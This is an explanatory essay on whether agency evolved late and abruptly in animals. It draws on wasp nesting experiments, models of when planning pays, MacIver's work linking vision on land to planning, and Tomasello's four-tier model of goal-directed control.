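# Did agency evolve late, and did it arrive in a leap?

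## What does it mean to say that agency came late, or came in a leap?

Agency is the capacity of a system to direct its own behaviour toward goals. Human beings have it, and most people would say dogs do too. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about which other organisms have it and when it first appeared. One common idea is that evolution produced complex, well-adapted behaviour first and creatures that pursue goals only later. Another is that agency arrived in a distinct step rather than gradually. People often hold both ideas, but the first is about the order in which these things evolved and the second is about how abruptly agency appeared.

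One difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit two descriptions. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, she brought it back to the threshold and went in again without it. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she repeated the visit every time. Perhaps the wasp was running through a fixed chain of responses, in which each act sets off the next. Or perhaps her goal was a safely stocked burrow, and she was checking the burrow before she put the cricket in it.

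The mechanical description became the famous one. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how cognitive scientists retold the anecdote for decades as proof that insect behaviour is rigid, although the results were mixed from the start. Fabre found another colony whose wasps, after two or three trials, dragged the cricket straight in. In a much more careful version of the experiment, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the visit was useful, because prey can easily jam in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

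More recent work on a related wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, gives a similarly mixed picture. Females of this species inspect their young before bringing more food. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 25 wasps refused a caterpillar at the start of an inspection, while 21 of 25 took one just afterwards, often less than a minute later. They conclude that the wasp's response depends on what she learns inside. However, the experiment compared responses before and after an inspection without varying what the wasp found, so the inspection might merely switch her from one routine to the next. The ethologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife had already varied the nest's contents in work on *Ammophila* published in 1941, which Keijzer also describes. When they changed the number of caterpillars in artificial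 plaster nests, the wasps adjusted how much food they brought, sometimes into the following day.

The University of Exeter reports a study in which digger wasps remembered up to nine nests at once, fed their young in order of age and changed the order if one died. So these wasps have a good deal of adaptive intelligence, which is the capacity to produce behaviour that fits varied circumstances, by whatever mechanism. This doesn't settle whether they are agents, because very simple mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks planned. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) gives the example of *Portia*, a spider that detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. On the account Okasha accepts, the spider picks a direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, without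 any planning.

Adaptive intelligence concerns what an organism manages to do, while agency concerns how it does it. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello making roughly this point, that agents are distinguished by directing and controlling their own actions, whatever those actions are.

### Four senses of "agent"

How much directing and controlling agency requires depends on what "agent" means. Okasha distinguishes four senses in which scholars use the word, and the date of agency's origin varies greatly depending on which one is chosen.

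In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something done to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a rat that moves its paw toward a lever. The rat is doing something because the immediate cause of the movement is inside it, which is not the case when an experimenter lifts the paw. By this standard, dividing cells and swimming bacteria are agents, so agency in this sense is at least as old as life. Beating hearts and many machines also qualify. Writers who credit single cells with "minimal agency" usually mean self-maintaining activity that responds to what is good or bad for the organism. The phrase is best reserved for this stronger sense.

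The intelligent sense comes from artificial intelligence, where an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. This includes thermostats and virtually every organism, even a plant that grows toward light. Agency in this sense is nearly as old as life, since it needs only cells that can sense and respond.

Economists have a rational sense of agency, which requires consistent choices. For instance, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. An animal whose choices meet conditions of this kind behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, which economists call utility, whatever goes on in its head. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and even insects for this consistency. Many animals with simple nervous systems make choices, so a natural starting date for this kind of agency is around the first nervous systems, though some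 biologists would extend choice to organisms that have none.

In the intentional sense, which philosophers of action mostly use, an agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs, desires and intentions. Some scholars think only *Homo sapiens* meets this standard and others think many vertebrates do, so the candidate dates for the origin of agency in this sense range from about 520 million to about 300,000 years ago. Across all four senses, the earliest candidate date is more than ten thousand times as long ago as the latest.

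If agency means only sensing circumstances and responding to them, the claim that agency came after adaptive intelligence is false more or less by definition, because nothing can fit its behaviour to varied circumstances without doing both. The claim also fails if intelligence is defined to include having goals. It is only worth arguing about if agency means something more than flexible response, such as acting from a representation of a goal, or planning, which means comparing the expected results of possible actions before acting. The wasp and the spider are interesting cases because they might respond flexibly without doing either.

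"Goal-directed" causes similar confusion. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello uses "goal-directed agent" for an organism that works as a feedback control system, meaning that it pursues a goal, decides how to pursue it in the current situation and monitors whether the behaviour is working. He assigns this kind of agency to early vertebrates. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog post about the book, explains his example of a foraging lizard, which has to leave its hiding place, go where the insects are and pick one out. A nematode worm, by contrast, just moves along, and food either enters its mouth or does not.

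Experimental psychologists mean something narrower by "goal-directed action". Okasha sets out two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, and on the causal connection between the action and that outcome. An animal that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting from habit, a learned response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. A lizard that stalks insects and corrects its course could count as a goal-directed agent for Tomasello without meeting Dickinson's criteria. In an older debate among biologists, an insect flying toward a light counted as goal-directed, although psychologists use the same insect as their example of behaviour that isn't. Evidence that behaviour is "goal-directed" in one of these senses is therefore not necessarily evidence that it is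 in another.

### Order and tempo

The late-arrival claim is that agency evolved after complex adaptive intelligence. Its main rival, the early-origin claim, is that agency is as old as life, or at least older than anything that could be called intelligence. The leap claim is that agency arrived in a distinct step, also called a stage-like transition. Its rival is that agency arrived gradually, with every generation about as much of an agent as the one before. All four combinations of these views on timing and pace are coherent.

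| | Agency arrived by small increments | Agency arrived in a distinct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agency came before complex adaptive intelligence | Self-sustaining chemistry shaded into cells that seek food and avoid harm. Clever behaviour evolved much later. | The first closed, self-maintaining cell was an agent and nothing before it was. Clever behaviour evolved much later. |
| Agency came after complex adaptive intelligence | Animals with many instincts and learned responses began to weigh outcomes in a few situations, and their descendants did so in more and more. | Animals with many instincts and learned responses acquired a new form of control, such as comparing outcomes before acting, and became agents with it. |

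Actual positions fall in different parts of the table. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that beliefs and desires require language, which makes agency in the intentional sense extremely late. His argument is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden origin, depending on how language arose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that any sharp line separates real beliefs and desires from merely apparent ones, so he could accept a late date, but a leap would fit badly with his view. Ball describes the possibility that agency is a matter of degree and extends in some measure to the simplest forms of life, which would make it early and gradual. He also reports the view that viruses fall short of true agency because they lack autonomy. Someone who thought autonomy was all-or-nothing could use that view to argue for an early leap.

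The difference between agents and non-agents can be real even if agency arrived gradually. As Okasha points out in discussing Dennett, a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on both sides. A defender of gradual change can therefore say that a bacterium has no beliefs and a human has many.

Evidence about order also doesn't settle tempo. If researchers established that only mammals and birds compare outcomes before acting, that would favour a late date, but it wouldn't show whether their ancestors passed through a long series of half-capable forms. A leap doesn't have to be quick in ordinary terms. A step that took ten million years would occupy less than 0.3% of the history of life, and an animal that breeds once a year would pass through ten million generations in that time. The leap claim rules out a long run of small increments in agency itself, however many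 years the change took.

### Late by which clock?

"Late" can mean late in the history of life, late relative to intelligence, or present in only a few lineages. These senses are easy to confuse, but agency could be late in one and not in another. Suppose agency began with the first vertebrates, and complex adaptive intelligence began later still, in some of their descendants. Agency would then be late in the history of life, but the late-arrival claim would still be false, because it is about when agency arose relative to intelligence within a line of descent.

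Whether agency evolved late is also a separate question from whether it is rare. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) discusses a type of account, which he finds in the work of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, where a simple trait evolves independently in many lineages (convergent evolution) and each lineage then moves through the same stages toward more complex forms. Pollon thinks this general story is empirically implausible. If something like it were true of agency, though, agency would have several dates of origin, and it could be late in every lineage and still be common today. An old capacity could also be rare now because most lineages lost it.

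This also limits what we can learn from the wasp. Living wasps are not ancestors of vertebrates. If they turned out to be clever without being agents, that would prove that cleverness doesn't require agency, but it would not tell us which came first in the line that led to mammals.

Rough dates for the main events help clarify the calendar sense of "late". If life is 3.5 billion years old and vertebrates are 520 million years old, about 85% of life's history had passed when vertebrates appeared, since (3,500 − 520) / 3,500 ≈ 0.85. The other rows are calculated the same way.

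| Event | Approximate date | Share of life's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.5 billion years ago | 0% |
| First nervous systems | 600 million years ago | 83% |
| First vertebrates | 520 million years ago | 85% |
| First mammals | 200 million years ago | 94% |
| First great apes | 15 million years ago | 99.6% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 99.99% |

Several of these dates are soft. Nerve cells rarely leave fossils, so the date for nervous systems is especially uncertain, and some researchers put the origin of life earlier than 3.5 billion years ago. It makes little difference to the percentages: with life at 4 billion years, vertebrates arrive at 87% instead of 85%. The choice of which agents to look for matters far more. Tomasello, for instance, places four successive types of agency in early vertebrates, early mammals, early apes and early humans, so his own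 answers run from 85% to well over 99%. (He calls two of the types "intentional" and "rational", but these are his own categories and shouldn't be read as Okasha's.)

Whether agency came late also depends on where we start counting. If nervous systems first appeared 600 million years ago and vertebrates 520 million years ago, vertebrates appeared (600 − 520) / 600, or about 13%, of the way through the history of nervous systems. Dating agency to early vertebrates therefore places it fairly early in that history, though late in the history of life as a whole. It doesn't settle whether agency came before or after complex adaptive intelligence.

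## Why would problems that need improvised responses favour agency?

A digger wasp's nesting routine works well unless someone keeps moving her cricket. An animal that kept the goal of a stocked burrow, and could find another way to reach it when the usual one failed, would cope better. A common argument for why agency evolved generalises from cases like this one. Tomasello begins his version by claiming that "Nature cannot build organisms biologically prepared for every contingency they might possibly encounter". He thinks this is why some organisms evolved into goal-directed agents.

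In less figurative terms, the argument has four premises:

- Organisms keep meeting situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met before.
- Natural selection can fit a particular response to a particular situation only if that situation came up often enough, over enough generations, for the response to affect survival or reproduction.
- An organism that represents a goal, and can work out which of its available actions would bring the goal about, can respond well to a situation that is new to its whole lineage.
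- In at least some habitats, the benefit of being able to do this is larger than its cost in energy, time and mistakes.

If all of these are true, selection favours organisms with goals in the habitats concerned.

Selection can equip an organism with a fixed response that handles any number of new situations, as long as the features that predicted success in the past still do. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Hatchlings have never seen their beach before, but the response works because natural beaches share this feature. It fails when a hotel puts lights behind the dunes. The argument that improvisation favours agency therefore depends on situations in which those features no longer predict success.

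Pursuing a goal also doesn't require much machinery. A feedback controller compares the current state with a target and acts to shrink the difference, which lets it correct for disturbances it has never met. This fails when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while. An animal that always moves closer to food will stay pressed against a fence with the food on the other side, even if the fence is short enough to walk around. It could solve the problem by planning or by following a good rule of thumb, like the one that takes the spider *Portia* around obstacles. Tomasello's argument covers any organism that controls its behaviour by feedback, but planning is a stronger form of agency and takes more resources, so the resources required matter most for planning.

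### How much novelty would pay for a planner?

Suppose an organism can detect 20 yes-or-no features of its situation, such as whether it is light and whether a predator is near. A table with a separate response for every combination would need 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. A planner that chooses among four actions at each step and looks five steps ahead compares 4^5 = 1,024 sequences of actions, which makes planning look about a thousand times more efficient.

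The comparison is misleading in several ways. Few responses depend on all 20 features. A rule such as "if something large is approaching fast, run" uses only two of them and covers all 2^18 = 262,144 combinations of the others, which is a quarter of the table. Looking up an entry also takes almost no computation, whereas the planner has to work through its sequences again at every decision. The number of sequences grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead, and at ten steps it is 4^10 = 1,048,576, as many as the table has entries. The planner also has to inherit or learn a model of what each action would lead to.

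Whether planning pays is then a matter of costs and benefits, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an organism with fixed responses succeeds in 20% of novel situations and a planner succeeds in 60%. Success is worth 10 units and planning costs 1 unit per situation. Assume also that both organisms do equally well in familiar situations. If a fraction *n* of situations is novel, the planner gains 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) × *n* = 4*n* units per situation on average, and it pays 1. It comes out ahead only if more than a quarter of situations are novel. This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

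| Change to the assumptions | Planning pays if the share of novel situations is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| Success is worth 40 units instead of 10 | 6% |
| Planning takes time, which lowers success in familiar situations by 0.05 | 33% |
| The organism plans only in novel situations, and spends 0.2 units per situation on recognising them | 7% |

High stakes greatly increase the advantage of planning. But an organism can get nearly the same advantage by relying on habit most of the time and planning only when habit is likely to fail, provided it can easily tell when that is.

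### When is it worth paying attention at all?

Planning is only useful if responding to the surroundings is useful, which isn't always the case. An organism can deal with an unpredictable danger by being permanently ready for it. Poison protects an animal from predators whether or not the animal notices them, although the animal also has to make the poison when no predators are around. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled the conditions under which organisms that respond to cues would replace organisms that are permanently ready.

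Their running example is a jellyfish. It can swim briskly all the time, which protects it from predators and wastes energy, or it can flee only when its touch receptors signal a predator. The touch cue is noisy. In the model, its intensity follows a bell curve centred on 0 when no predator is there and on *y* when there is one, so *y* measures how good the sensor is. The jellyfish flees if the cue is stronger than its threshold. Each unit of *y* costs *k* units of fitness, because sensors use energy. (This cost can be considerable: a blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy.) A mutant that reads cues spreads if

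*C* × (1 − false alarm rate) − *M* × (miss rate) > *ky*

Turner and colleagues define the complexity of the environment as *C*/*M*. *C* is the benefit of staying calm when no predator is there, multiplied by how often that is the case. *M* is the loss from failing to flee a predator, multiplied by how often one is there. When the ratio is close to 1, fleeing needlessly and failing to flee a predator matter about equally. When it is close to 0, missing a predator is so much worse that always fleeing is hard to beat.

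In one of the paper's worked cases, *C* is about 5, *M* is 10 and *k* is 1. A jellyfish with a fairly poor sensor (*y* = 1.2) and its threshold halfway between the two curves, at 0.6, stays calm in 72.6% of safe moments and misses 27.4% of predators. This gives it 5 × 0.726 − 10 × 0.274 ≈ 0.89, which is less than the 1.2 that the sensor takes from its payoff, so the mutant dies out. A jumpier jellyfish with the same sensor but a threshold of 0 stays calm in only half of the safe moments but misses just 11.5% of predators. It gets 5 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.115 = 1.35, which is more than 1.2, so it spreads.

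Turner and colleagues agree with the older view that complex environments favour the use of cues, but they add that a suitable bias can make up for a crude sensor. They also found that increasing danger doesn't reliably push organisms toward more sophisticated behaviour. If predators become deadlier, a population whose sensors are still crude goes back to ignoring cues, while a population whose sensors are already good invests in better ones.

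In Turner and colleagues' model, cognition means only using cues, without any learning or planning. The model therefore supports the undisputed claim that variable surroundings can favour flexible responses, but an organism can use cues very well without representing a goal.

### When does planning beat habit?

Malcolm MacIver, a neuroscientist and engineer at Northwestern University, has argued in a series of studies that planning became worthwhile when vertebrates moved onto land, because they could see farther there. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so fast reactions matter more to it than deliberation. An animal that sees a threat from far away has time to consider what to do.

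Fossils support the part of this story about eyesight. MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues (2017), in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates*, found that the eyes of the fish that gave rise to land animals tripled in size and moved from the sides of the head to the top long before fins became limbs. Northwestern Engineering's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017) reports that the team measured 59 fossils and that the average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over 12 million years. Bigger eyes add very little visual range under water, but a fish that lifted its eyes above the surface could see about 70 times as far. (MacIver's later work puts this at 100 times.) One group that returned to living in water full-time also returned to smaller eyes, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing through air. The fossils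 aren't direct evidence about planning, because eye sockets don't show what an animal did with the extra warning.

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested whether planning would have helped by simulating prey that try to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Safety is at least fourteen moves away. The predator moves 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It chases the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random. Before each move, prey that plan imagine up to 5,000 future states, including the predator's replies, much as a chess program does, and strongly favour the move with the best expected result. Prey that rely on habit choose a complete path from a stock of paths that have worked before, favouring those with the best record, and follow it to the end whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver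 filled this stock with successful paths from the best planner, so that the prey using habit wouldn't do worse merely for lack of experience.

In one set of runs, the grid was open, like the open sea, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. The farther the prey could see, the more it gained from extra planning. But prey that relied on habit did about as well as the best planners at every range, because nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid and a memorised route was good enough.

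In the other runs, which imitated land, the prey could see any distance except through obstacles. Mugan and MacIver varied the number of obstacles and found that planning clearly beat habit only when they filled a moderate share of cells, roughly 8% to 15% by their measure. Nearly open terrain had nowhere to hide, and dense terrain left few routes to choose from. In patchy terrain, the prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way. This advantage also depended on long sight. When the prey's view was cut to five cells or fewer in the same terrain, planners survived no better than habit-driven prey with a long view. Mugan and MacIver compare the favourable landscapes to savanna.

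They also tested prey that followed habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned as they moved into well-connected parts, where predator and prey had more routes open to them. These prey survived about as well as those that always planned. This is the arrangement from the cost-benefit example that saves on planning, with the layout of the terrain as the signal for when to plan.

Live mice behave in ways that resemble the simulated planners. In *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (2024), Lai, Espinosa and colleagues put mice in an arena with obstacles and a robot that pursued them with puffs of air. With both the robot and the obstacles present, the mice took more varied paths and paused more often. During the pauses they peeked around obstacles and lured the robot into positions that made escape easier. The mice might have been planning or following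 learned rules about robots and corners, and watching them can't show which.

The habit-driven prey was a weak comparison for planning, because it couldn't react to the predator once it had chosen a path. Even the wasps in Brockmann's experiment were more responsive. A prey animal with a simple rule, such as keeping an obstacle between itself and the predator, would react to every move without planning, but Mugan and MacIver didn't test one. Their results therefore show that planning beats blind repetition in patchy terrain, but not how much of that advantage a good simple rule would provide.

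Unlike any real animal, the planner also had a perfect map of the terrain, an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, and no penalty for computing. In their supplementary notes, Mugan and MacIver accept that their planning method isn't biologically feasible. Four options over six steps already give 4^6 = 4,096 states to evaluate, and a single trial in a cluttered grid took about two hours to compute. They suggest that real animals use a method that needs less computation, such as choosing a few subgoals and leaving the movements in between to habit. The simulation also measured how well ready-made planners survive. Nothing in it reproduced, mutated or had to feed a larger brain, so the claim that planning would evolve under these conditions is inferred from the survival rates.

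Reptiles are an awkward case for the theory. Many of them live on land and see well, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver consider several explanations. Researchers may not have looked hard enough, or a lizard's eyes may be too close to the ground to see over the grass. They favour the explanation that planning takes more computation than a cold-blooded animal's brain can do. Among animals heavier than a kilogram, warm-blooded species have brains 10 to 40 times as large, relative to body size, as cold-blooded ones, and warmth makes neurons work faster. If this is right, animals can live where planning would help them and still not evolve the ability.

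### New problems solved without a planner

Even where planning is useful, it might not be necessary, because several other processes also produce good responses to new problems.

The immune system is an example. The body makes billions of B cells, and randomly shuffled gene segments give them receptors of different shapes. When a virus arrives, the few cells whose receptors happen to bind to it multiply. Their descendants mutate at a high rate, and the ones that bind better multiply more. Within a few weeks, the blood carries antibodies closely fitted to a molecule that may not have existed a year earlier. No cell represents the aim of stopping the infection or predicts what its antibody will do.

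This works even though most B cells never match anything, because the body can easily do without them. A mouse with an owl overhead can't try out a thousand escapes and keep the best one, because a single failure could kill it.

A honeybee swarm also divides the work of choosing a nest among many bees. When a colony splits, the departing swarm hangs from a branch while scouts look for a suitable cavity. A scout that finds one returns and dances to advertise it, dancing more for a better site. Other scouts follow the directions in the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves. Each scout gradually stops dancing, so a poor site loses its supporters before they recruit many others, while support for a good site grows. The swarm leaves when enough scouts have gathered at one site. Most scouts visit only one cavity, so hardly any bee compares the options.

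One could reasonably call the whole swarm an agent, since it compares sites before it moves. In that case, the bees are evidence against the need for individual planning, but not against the need for agency. Either way, immune systems and swarms each handle new instances of one very old problem. Selection had millions of years to shape the bees' procedure for choosing nests, and that procedure is of no use for anything else. The argument from unforeseen contingencies is strongest for problems that have no such dedicated procedure.

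Trial-and-error learning is more general. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats scrabbled about until they found the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials they got out faster, but usually without the sudden improvement that would suggest they understood the mechanism.

How well this works depends on the feedback. Suppose that only one of the 1,024 five-step sequences from the earlier example succeeds. A learner that gets no reward until the end will need about 500 attempts on average, even if it never repeats one. If every correct step brings a small reward, the learner can test the four options at each step in turn and will need at most 20 tries. A planner with an accurate model could succeed at the first attempt. Dennett made this distinction between Skinnerian creatures, which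 learn from the rewards and punishments their actions bring, and Popperian creatures, which first try actions out in an inner model of the world, where a bad idea does no harm.

Learning also changes the calculation. The 25% threshold assumed a rival that succeeds in only 20% of novel situations. If a learner succeeds in 50% of them and uses up nothing extra, planning adds 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 unit in each novel situation, the same amount it uses up. Planning then has no net benefit in any mixture of novel and familiar situations. Whether planning is worth having therefore depends at least as much on how good the alternatives are as on how variable the world is.

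Imitation can look even more like planning. An animal might recognise a situation like one in which it saw another animal succeed, and copy what that animal did. It could carry out a long series of well-chosen steps this way without predicting where any of them lead. Some young chimpanzees spend years around adults that crack nuts with stones before they can do it themselves. An observer who saw only the finished skill might conclude that the chimpanzee had worked out the method for itself. To tell imitation from planning, one has to look at cases where there is nobody successful to copy, or where a change in the problem makes the copied action useless, because an imitator should do worse than a planner there. The first animal to crack a nut had no other to copy, though it may have succeeded by accident.

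Planning also has trouble with novelty, which is often left out of the argument. A planner predicts the results of its actions from what it already knows, so its predictions would be worthless in a completely unfamiliar world. Planning works well when familiar parts are arranged in a new way, as in a chase through scattered bushes. An animal can't learn the escape by repetition, because the positions are different every time and a mistake is fatal, but predators and bushes behave much as they always have. In problems like this, planning has an advantage that the substitutes can't easily match. How often a typical animal faces such problems is an empirical question, and they may not be very common.

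### Why do most animals plan so little?

If planning were as broadly useful as the argument suggests, one might expect many lineages to have evolved a lot of it. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar make an observation that counts against this in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023), a post about what AI researchers might learn from evolution. They start from the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, whose ancestors looked nothing alike. The physics of moving fast through water favours only a few shapes, so both lineages evolved nearly the same one.

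They find agency, by contrast, in many kinds of animal. They use the word in Dennett's sense, where a creature counts as an agent if we can usefully explain its behaviour by its goals. But most animals are agents only to a limited extent. To predict what an animal will do, we usually need to know a good deal about its instincts, habits and limits as well as its goal. They offer the preliminary guess that information processing uses a lot of resources and that more coherent forms of agency need more of it, so the benefits of extra agency often don't justify the resources it takes.

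Kulveit and Hadshar don't measure how agentic animals are, which makes this guess hard to test. Still, it fits the other evidence fairly well. In the cost-benefit example, planning has no advantage below some level of novelty, and Mugan and MacIver found that habit was good enough in most of the landscapes they tried. There are other possible explanations. Planning might benefit many more animals but need preconditions that few lineages have, such as long-range vision or a warm brain. Or simple forms of learning and imitation might already provide most of the benefit. Each explanation could be true of some animals, so a lizard and a bee might plan little for different reasons.

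Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss how animals with similar minds can keep creating new problems for each other. In surroundings of fixed complexity, an animal gains less from each further improvement in its ability to model them. But if the important part of its surroundings is other animals with similar minds, every improvement on one side makes the problem harder for the other. Kulveit and Hadshar offer this as one hypothesis about why higher intelligence evolved separately in apes, crows, whales and elephants, which are all social. The hypothesis concerns intelligence, not agency as such, but rivals that adapt to an animal's behaviour are also a good source of situations in which a fixed response stops working.

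### What usefulness implies about date and tempo

Changing and unpredictable surroundings are as old as life. Bacteria have always had to deal with food running out and with new poisons. If variability alone were enough to produce agency, agency should be very old, which is roughly what defenders of the early-origin claim think about its minimal forms. Someone who thinks planning came late has to identify a later change that made planning more useful or easier. Being able to see far across patchy land would make it more useful, and warm brains would make it easier.

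Even then, the date isn't settled. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably first evolved for calmer problems than escaping from predators. An early mammal that found its way by smell could have used planning in new territory to reach an insect nest without passing a predator's den, then relied on habit once the route was familiar. On this view, the open, patchy landscapes extended an ability that already existed. They also note that jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, show the best evidence of planning among invertebrates and have unusually sharp vision. If these animals do plan, planning evolved more than once, and the vertebrates' move to land can date at most one of its origins.

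Planning could evolve gradually even if selection starts to favour it at a sharp threshold. In the invented example, selection switches from opposing planning to favouring it when the share of novel situations passes 25%, but planning itself could still improve a little at a time. That would depend on a small amount of planning bringing a small benefit, and Mugan and MacIver's simulation suggests that it might not always. In the open grid, seeing farther made no detectable difference to prey that imagined only 100 future states, but it clearly helped prey that imagined 1,000. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what a tenfold increase in imagined states corresponds to in a brain.

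In the jellyfish model, cue-reading starts abruptly and then improves gradually. It can't spread until a mutant appears with a workable combination of sensor and threshold, after which both evolve in small steps. If planning evolved the same way, the first planner whose ability spread would have been distinctly new in its population, though it might have been barely better at planning than its parents.

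## What is the case that agency came late?

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello makes the fullest case that agency began long after life and behaviour did. He argues that, at four points in the lineage leading to humans, animals gained a new way of controlling what they do.

He thinks mammals seem more intelligent than insects and spiders because the individual mammal has more control over what it does. In *Die Evolution des Handelns* (2024), the German edition of the book, he points out that more complex behaviour can't explain the impression, since ants build anthills, spiders weave webs and bees direct their hivemates to nectar, all of which is at least as complex as anything a mammal does. Evolved biology mostly controls what an ant does, whereas a squirrel inherits the urge to hide nuts but has to decide where to put each one. Similarly, he would credit an animal with agency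 over its diet if sweetness is only one of several things it weighs, but not if it has to eat every sweet thing it finds.

### Feedback control, with and without a goal

Tomasello models agents as feedback control systems, which compare a goal with what they perceive and act if the two differ. A lizard hunting a cricket turns each time the cricket jumps, and stops once it has caught the cricket because its goal is met. A thermostat controls temperature in the same way. As Spinuzzi notes in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency* (2023), Tomasello thinks no other design can produce flexible, intelligent action.

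Tomasello's example of an animal that isn't an agent is *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, and Evolution* (2023) explains his reasoning. The worm has only 302 neurons, which makes it hard to imagine that it has a goal, let alone several ways of reaching one. It moves when it runs out of bacteria to eat or detects something harmful, but he considers these responses purely mechanical. For him, an agent has to act flexibly toward its goal even in unfamiliar situations.

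The worm is a harder case than this suggests. It uses a kind of feedback when it crawls toward an attractive smell, comparing the smell's strength now with its strength a moment ago and turning more often if the smell is fading. It can also learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. If a thermostat has the basic structure of an agent, it is hard to see why the worm doesn't.

Tomasello could reply that the worm only follows a rule about changes in smell, whereas the lizard has a goal and varies its means of reaching it. That is a reasonable distinction, but it isn't part of the feedback model. The lizard then differs from the worm in how it represents its goal and how many ways it has to reach that goal, and animals could differ by degree in both.

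### Four layers of control

In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello (2024) proposes that early vertebrates were the first goal-directed agents. He describes them as limited to go/no-go decisions, in which an animal either carries out an action or doesn't. If something changes, it can freeze and then decide again. He uses lizards as living models of these animals. He proposes that the evolutionary pressure came from the unpredictability of other animals, since a lizard hunts insects that dart about and has to avoid being eaten while it does so.

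Lizards can do more than repeat a fixed strike. In 2012 Manuel Leal and Brian Powell reported that tropical anole lizards could remove a plastic lid to get food, a task unlike anything in their normal feeding. The lizards used more than one technique, and when the experimenters switched the food to another lid, some learned to open that one instead. This is the kind of flexibility in a new situation that Tomasello requires. It doesn't show that lizards are restricted to go/no-go decisions, because a claim about what they can't do needs a different kind of evidence.

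Early mammals added what he calls an executive tier, a second control system that supervises the first. It lets an animal imagine several possible actions and their likely results, choose one action and hold back the others. Spinuzzi's summary links this partly to competition with other members of the species, which rewards planning before acting. Mammals also spend longer as juveniles, so they have more time to learn the results of their actions.

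The main examples are squirrels and rats. A squirrel that wants a nut on a lower branch can jump down or go back along its branch and climb down the trunk. In Tomasello's example, as emptywheel reports it, the squirrel looks from the nut to the trunk and back before it moves, and Tomasello takes this to mean that it is considering both routes. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists noticed that rats also hesitate and look back and forth at a fork in a maze. But an animal might look around only to judge a distance, or because two habits conflict. Experiments that change the value of an outcome provide better evidence than glances do.

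It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal is comparing its options. Suppose the squirrel rates the trunk 7 out of 10 and the jump 9, and will accept anything above 5. If it makes go/no-go decisions, it takes whichever route it notices first, and averages 8 if it is equally likely to notice either one first. If it compares the routes, it always gets 9. But it would also always get 9 if the better route attracted it more strongly, without any comparison.

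Tomasello's solution is to look for cases in which the strongest pull is toward the wrong option. His examples come from human infants. An eight-month-old who has found a toy under one cloth will often search there again, even after watching someone hide the toy under a different cloth. Infants don't reliably search under the new cloth until around 11 months. He infers that the older infants have attended to both cloths and made a real choice between them. This is plausible, but the older infants may just have better memories, so that seeing the toy disappear affects them more strongly than the old habit of reaching.

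Great apes have a further tier that monitors the executive tier and intervenes when a decision is going wrong. According to emptywheel's *Great Apes As Rational Agents*, Tomasello traces this mainly to competition for fruit, which grows in scattered clumps that ripen at different times. Chimpanzees forage in small groups where the dominant animal takes what it wants. A subordinate eats better if it can predict what its rivals will do, and Tomasello thinks this favoured apes that understood why others act as they do.

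He cites a range of evidence for this:

- Chimpanzees strip leaves from a twig so that it will fit into a termite hole.
- When an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shakes the empty one, a chimpanzee picks the other cup, as if it had reasoned that no noise means no food.
- Chimpanzees that have learned from experience which of two box lids is see-through use this to take food that a human competitor can't see them taking.
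- Apes that had earned rewards for standing blocks on end closely inspected a block that kept falling over because of a hidden weight.

Of these, the block experiment bears most directly on the extra tier, because the apes stopped pursuing the goal in the usual way and looked for what was wrong. Tomasello (2023) adds in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that apes monitor how uncertain they are and take this into account when they decide. The twig and the cups are evidence that apes understand causes, but an animal might understand causes without examining its own decisions.

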